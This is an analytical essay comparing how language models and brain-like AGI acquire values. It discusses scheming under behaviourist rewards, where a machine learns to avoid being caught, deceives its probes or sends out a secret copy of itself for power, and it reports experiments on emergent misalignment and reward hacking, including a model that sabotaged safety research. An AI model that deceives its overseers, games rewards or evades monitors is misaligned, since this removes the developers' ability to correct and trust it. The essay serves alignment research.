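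Byrnes thinks the simplicity of "don't steal" could lead a machine to prefer it over a rule with exceptions only if the machine has no evidence either way, because reinforcement learners pick up exceptions easily. A program that plays Pac-Man, for example, can learn that touching the ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. His claim is slightly too strong, since a machine that had got away with one theft in a thousand might keep the simpler rule for a long time. But a machine that never stopped learning would keep collecting evidence, and a planner could work out the exception for itself.

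Engineers could also set traps by giving the machine seemingly safe opportunities to break a rule and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes thinks the machine would learn to recognise traps and would still break the rule when it was safe to. He compares it to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot killed the guards and left the gate open, we would still expect him to leave. Similarly, someone who likes scones and buys a bad one learns that this one was bad but still likes good scones.

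The prisoner is a slightly unfair example, because he wanted freedom long before anyone punished him for seeking it, and a machine might have no such wish. But the example fits any rule the machine would benefit from breaking. Byrnes would still set traps, to check whether something has gone wrong rather than to make the machine good.

He also argues that a machine trained like this would readily send out a secret copy of itself to gain money and power, since a rich and powerful ally outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because learning algorithms don't generally find the best possible strategy. He originally gave more weight to the idea that a machine would move gradually from flattery to manipulation to mind control, but played it down after a reader criticised it. One can accept that behaviourist rewards teach a machine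 to avoid getting caught and still doubt that it would go as far as he expects.

Evidence from language models doesn't settle the matter. Byrnes agreed in 2025 that RLHF had not produced models that wanted to escape and seize power. But he noted that models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, often lied and cheated. Their lies were easy to spot, so developers could train them away, but that success shows little about undetected lies.

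### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A child who feels bad at the thought of taking his sister's biscuit has a reason not to take it even when he is home alone. Byrnes thinks human social drives, including Approval Reward, work this way, and that a machine will need the same type of reward. Part of the reward function would depend on the machine's thoughts, which it would detect much as researchers use small programs called probes to detect concepts inside a trained network.

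Suppose engineers add a probe for the thought of taking what belongs to someone else, and the machine loses 2 whenever it carries out a plan in which the probe detects that thought. A theft that nobody will discover is then worth 1 − 2, or −1. The machine leaves the biscuit alone because the penalty no longer depends on whether anybody is watching.

A reader of Byrnes's essay asked whether his own argument would apply again, since no probe is perfect. If the probe misses one thought about theft in ten, the machine will learn that some ways of thinking about theft bring a penalty of 2 and others bring none. It could come to take things while thinking of them as borrowed, or as no longer needed. People do this constantly, and they also describe their own conduct more kindly than other people's. Byrnes partly agreed. He said the argument also applies to curiosity, the best-known reward in machine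 learning that depends on more than visible conduct, and he thinks curiosity makes a machine harder to align.

Still, a probe may be harder to evade than a parent. A machine can plan a theft for when its owner is out, but to plan to deceive its probe it has to think about what it wants to hide, and that thought should trigger the penalty. This protects against deliberate evasion, but not against the machine gradually coming to describe its actions in kinder terms without planning to deceive anything. The probe also has to keep recognising the concept of theft as the machine's concepts change, which is a problem for any label inside a learning system.

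Byrnes admits his essay doesn't explain exactly how the pessimistic argument fails for rewards of this kind, or why it fails for most people. By the end of 2025, he had come to see setting a concept's value by hand and giving a machine social drives as two points on one spectrum. He thought both had severe problems that might or might not be solvable.

Some of this could be tested without a brain-like AGI. In a comment on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader proposed putting simple agents in toy worlds and penalising internal activity that accompanies misbehaviour at the start of training. Researchers would vary the worlds and the penalties and map the conditions under which the agents learn to misbehave quickly, slowly or never. In the biscuit example, they could first train an agent until it knew which thefts nobody would discover, and then keep training it with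 the probe switched on. If it went on leaving the biscuits alone and the probe could still read its thoughts, the penalty would have prevented thefts that punishment alone could not. If it started stealing, researchers could look inside it to find out what it now thought it was doing.

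## What language models take from human text besides knowledge

Language models seem to pick up human norms just by predicting what people write. For example, a chatbot usually apologises when a user points out a mistake, although nobody designed a drive to make it sorry. Setting a concept's value by hand, using a judge trained on text and probing for thoughts of theft are all ways to engineer such norms.

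To apologise as a decent person would, a machine needs the concept of an apology, which includes what counts as a wrong and what the injured person expects. It also needs a repertoire of human-like behaviour, so that it can word an apology to suit a business letter or a quarrel between brothers, and a disposition to apologise when it has done wrong, even if it gains nothing by doing so. The human-text advantage covers the concepts, the repertoire and the dispositions, but a brain-like AGI that read the same text would acquire some of these more easily than others.

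### Does a grasp of human values make alignment easier?

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long debate about the first ingredient. Barnett thought GPT-4 should have made three well-known pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more hopeful: Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

Barnett distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A machine *understands* human values if it can predict what people would call good or bad. Its makers have *identified* those values if they have a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person could. The machine *cares* about the values if it tries to bring about good outcomes. A machine could understand human values without helping anyone identify them, because it might lie or stay silent when asked.

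Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected a powerful AI to understand people. But he thinks its researchers also expected identification to be hard. In his view, GPT-4 had come close to achieving it, since it generally gave sensible answers to moral questions and did what users meant. In a 2017 talk, Soares had used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to make that sort of mistake.

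Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict people's judgements. He said the hard part is putting something into a machine's preferences, while putting it into the machine's predictions is straightforward in theory. Bensinger asked for a concrete way that skill with language would make a superintelligence safer.

Part of the disagreement was about how much information engineers still have to supply. If a world model contains a million concepts, picking out one of them takes

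log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

yes-or-no choices, which is far fewer than anyone would need to write out human values from nothing. One commenter put the hopeful view this way: a programmer can now refer to human values with a line of code that asks GPT what is good. But a line of code that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, as another pointed out, and nobody thinks that solves the problem.

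Others objected that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into the machine could share its world model and follow its reasoning. That would make the advice much better, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to take it. If engineers turned the advice into a reward, a capable machine would find the adviser's mistakes, as it would with any judge trained on text.

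Barnett seems to be right that identifying human values has become much easier. His point applies almost equally to brain-like AGI, because its engineers could let it read what language models read or consult a language model. Language models therefore have no lasting advantage in grasping human concepts, except for things that people rarely put into words.

Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting human preferences and having them fits a brain-like AGI better than it fits GPT-4. A reader asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted them, which is a fair question because GPT-4's predictions are its actions. In a brain-like AGI, the world model and the value function are separate parts, so engineers could check whether the value function assigned any value to a concept.

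Language models learn what honesty means before developers start to shape their conduct. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, thinks this makes honesty more likely to end up among their motives, though he acknowledges that having the concept doesn't guarantee the motive. Evolution couldn't give people the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently no human brain contained that concept. Developers of a brain-like AGI could get the same benefit as developers of language models by letting it read before they rewarded it for acting.

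### A repertoire of characters

Three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate an enormous cast of characters. Their reason is that a model can't predict a story or a forum argument without tracking what the people in it want. In one of their examples, a base model continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model had him write a lukewarm reference.

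Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something roughly like a character in a story.

Some of the evidence comes from models' slips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged it. Text is the obvious source of such habits, since developers had no reason to reward them.

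Evidence from inside the networks is more persuasive. According to Marks and colleagues, Lu and others (2025) found a pattern of activity that marks how Assistant-like a character is. The same pattern exists in models that have only been pretrained, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. So the character was already available when post-training began. But Marks and colleagues warn that what a model has kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than what it has learned since, which would make their theory look better than it is.

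A well-read brain-like AGI would know all these characters too, and could write David's reference or an apology in the style of any novelist. But a language model has to produce somebody's behaviour every time it writes, and the text it learned from determines whose behaviour is likely. A brain-like AGI would instead play a character when it placed a high value on a plan to do so. It would have no default character unless its engineers used a language model to suggest its actions.

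Most people who act kindly aren't preparing a betrayal, so we usually trust kindness. Byrnes thinks the same inference is reasonable for language models that imitate people, but not for a brain-like AGI that can imitate a kind person perfectly whenever this is useful.

### Reading about AIs and acting like one

Descriptions alone can change what a language model does. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others (2023), who trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had given it no examples of Pangolin doing so.

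*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether descriptions of AIs also affect how well a model behaves. Its researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable weights, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI:

- The first version learned from ordinary web text.
- For the second, a filter removed most documents about AI, including stories about evil machines.
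- The third got ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved badly, amounting to about 1 per cent of the total.
- The fourth got ordinary text plus a similar amount about AIs that behaved well in difficult situations, often after considering something worse.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents for each. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

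| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text chose badly slightly less than half the time, and documents about bad AIs only raised that to about half, the rate expected from random choice. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make models behave badly. It is much better evidence that stories about good AIs help, especially as the improvement extended to questions without matching documents.

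The effect also lasted through post-training, in which all four models got the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training worked almost as well, and took about a tenth as much invented text. After post-training, the model given late examples chose badly 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the one that saw them throughout.

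After post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply become what they read about. The researchers suggest that a model that has read many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They trained each version only once, and the test was to choose between two written answers, which is very different from running a business or managing a laboratory.

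A brain-like AGI could read the same documents, about 15 million in all, and learn that AIs usually refuse to deceive their developers and that people hope they will refuse. In the queue example, reading them would change *p*, its estimate of how people would react, but not *w*, the weight it gives to their reaction. If it already wanted people's approval, the documents would show it how an AI could earn that approval.

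### One bad habit and a different character

A language model that gets its dispositions from a character can lose them when the character changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave bad answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice.

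Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when they trained models on secure code. *Emergent Misalignment*, their earlier conference paper, reports that it also disappeared when they kept the insecure code but gave a harmless reason for writing it, such as a class on computer security. The code was insecure with or without that reason, so the misalignment depended on what writing it implied about the writer.

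The persona selection model explains this with a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(c | y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | c)

Here c is a character the model might be playing, y is the behaviour in a training example, and P(y | c) is how likely that character is to behave that way. Suppose a model gives a malicious character a probability of 0.1 per cent and a decent one the rest. If the malicious character is 50 times as likely as the decent one to hide a flaw in someone's code, one such example raises the probability of the malicious character to about 5 per cent, a second to 71 per cent and a third to 99 per cent. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both characters would write it, so the probability stays at 0.1 per cent.

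These numbers are invented, and real models are much less tidy. Giving bad answers a fifth of the time is far below 99 per cent, and Marks and colleagues think the claim that all later training revises probabilities in this way is somewhat too strong. But they cite work on GPT-4o that supports the general idea. Wang and others (2025) found a pattern of activity that grew stronger in the misaligned models, and they could increase or reduce bad behaviour by turning it up or down. In pretraining documents, the same pattern appears in quotations from morally dubious characters.

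*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This would explain the bad answers without the model taking on a new character. It is harder to explain this way why models trained on secure code didn't give such answers, since that training is just as narrow. The erosion may still be part of the explanation, because insecure code could wear away safety training faster than secure code does. Nobody has yet established how the bad behaviour spreads.

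Anthropic found something similar in its 2025 study of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a wish for world domination. That wish went away when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. This result matters more for everyday development than the insecure code result, because a developer could reward cheating by accident. Good reading doesn't seem to be enough protection. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether its documents about good AIs would prevent emergent misalignment, and they didn't.

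Language models seem to acquire dispositions in bundles because those dispositions occur together in people. People who hide flaws in a customer's code, for example, are more likely than others to be dishonest elsewhere. A brain-like AGI that earned reward by cheating on code would first learn that cheating on code earns reward. Whether it also cheated at other things would depend on its rewards and on which concepts its value function grouped together. Some bundling might therefore occur here too if feelings spread between neighbouring concepts, as Millidge suggests. Without bundling, a single lesson, good or bad, would change the machine's character less.

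### How much comes from reinforcement learning?

Byrnes's claim that language models get nearly all their skill from imitation rests partly on his made-up example of a difficult proof. The number of factors of ten that a stage of training contributes is

log₁₀(chance after / chance before)

and the table applies this to his figures. The last column shows how many more successes each stage would produce in 1,000 attempts.

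| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Factors of ten gained | Successes gained per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 47 | 1 |
| Training on feedback | 1% | 1 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% | 1.5 | 290 |

In this invented example, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance of success improves, but only one of the 300 successes. Both descriptions are correct. Byrnes prefers the first because the hardest part of finding a proof is getting from random symbols to something worth considering. That is reasonable, but the exact percentage means little because it depends on the length of the string. A model choosing at random from 50,000 tokens would have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁵² of writing a particular string of 11 tokens. For 100 tokens, the chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰,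 and pretraining's share of the improvement would rise from 95 per cent to more than 99.

We can also learn little about dispositions from the calculation. A model that has read human text can already both lie and tell the truth, so later training can shift which it does without a change of 47 factors of ten. In the example, the later stages multiply the odds of a correct proof by about 430, from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 7. If training multiplied the odds of a bad habit by the same amount, a model that lied 2 per cent of the time would come to lie 90 per cent of the time. Nearly all of a model's skill could therefore come from human text while a small amount of reinforcement learning determined its character.

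Byrnes makes a related argument in *Foom & Doom 2* with three pie charts. The charts have no numbers, so suppose that after pretraining 40 per cent of a model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 2 per cent is nice only until there is a chance for betrayal, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on feedback removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. It treats both kinds of nice behaviour alike, so they remain in a ratio of 20 to 1, and the treacherous kind makes up about 5 per cent of the total. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems then rewards whatever succeeds. If it made treacherous behaviour ten times as common relative to the other kind, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1.

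His evidence for this last step was modest. Users had noticed such models lying and cheating, but some of this behavior came from faulty training tasks that models could pass by cheating, and he expected developers to fix those tasks.

By 2026 reinforcement learning's share had grown, but nobody has a good measure of it. Anthropic reports that post-training grew substantially during 2025, expects it to keep growing, and worries that longer post-training could make AIs less like human characters. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their theory getting worse at predicting Claude's behaviour during that year, but they hadn't measured this. Computing time would be a poor measure of reinforcement learning's share. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning spends most of its computing on generating attempts and changes the model's weights relatively little.

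Experiments on whether post-training teaches anything really new have given mixed results. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and others (2025), who found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, and Donoway and others (2025), in whose experiment small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

Post-training can create preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind it favours, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. They asked it to continue the user's words, not to answer as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the same model before post-training typically gave each about an even chance. The preference is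 decent, but it didn't come directly from predicting human text. If post-training keeps growing, more of a language model's dispositions may come from what developers reward, as a brain-like AGI's would.

### When both have read the same books

| What human text offers | In a language model | In a brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Learned by prediction | Learned by prediction, probably about as well |
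| Repertoire | The usual source of everything it writes | Available when a plan calls for it |
| Dispositions | Come with the character that training selects | Last only if its rewards support them |

A brain-like AGI that absorbed human culture would close most of the gap in knowledge and skill. How much of the gap in dispositions remained would depend on its reward function. With something like Approval Reward, it would have a reason to live up to what it had read.

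A brain-like AGI's good conduct might then be harder to undo than a language model's. Training a language model to write insecure code can change its character, because only training maintains that character. A reward function that made dishonesty unpleasant for the AGI would keep doing so after a bad lesson. But if the engineers had written the reward function badly, it would keep weakening any good habits the AGI had learned.

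Carlsmith thinks developers mainly need AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, and that strange motives could still produce such refusals, so a machine could be safe without being very human. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. This makes the loss of human-like dispositions less alarming, although he also thinks people would find it harder to predict how alien motives will apply in a new situation. Prediction would be harder still for a machine that kept learning from reward throughout its life.

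A language model and a brain-like AGI could keep a promise for different reasons. The language model keeps it because training has made a promise-keeping character likely, and it may break the next one if something in the conversation or in later training makes another character more likely. The brain-like AGI keeps it because it values keeping the promise more than breaking it, and it may break the next one if it would benefit from doing so and its reward function doesn't penalize it for that. Language model developers therefore have to ask what sort of character each piece of training implies, while developers of brain-like AGI have to ask how their reward function responds when the AGI thinks of breaking a promise that nobody else remembers.
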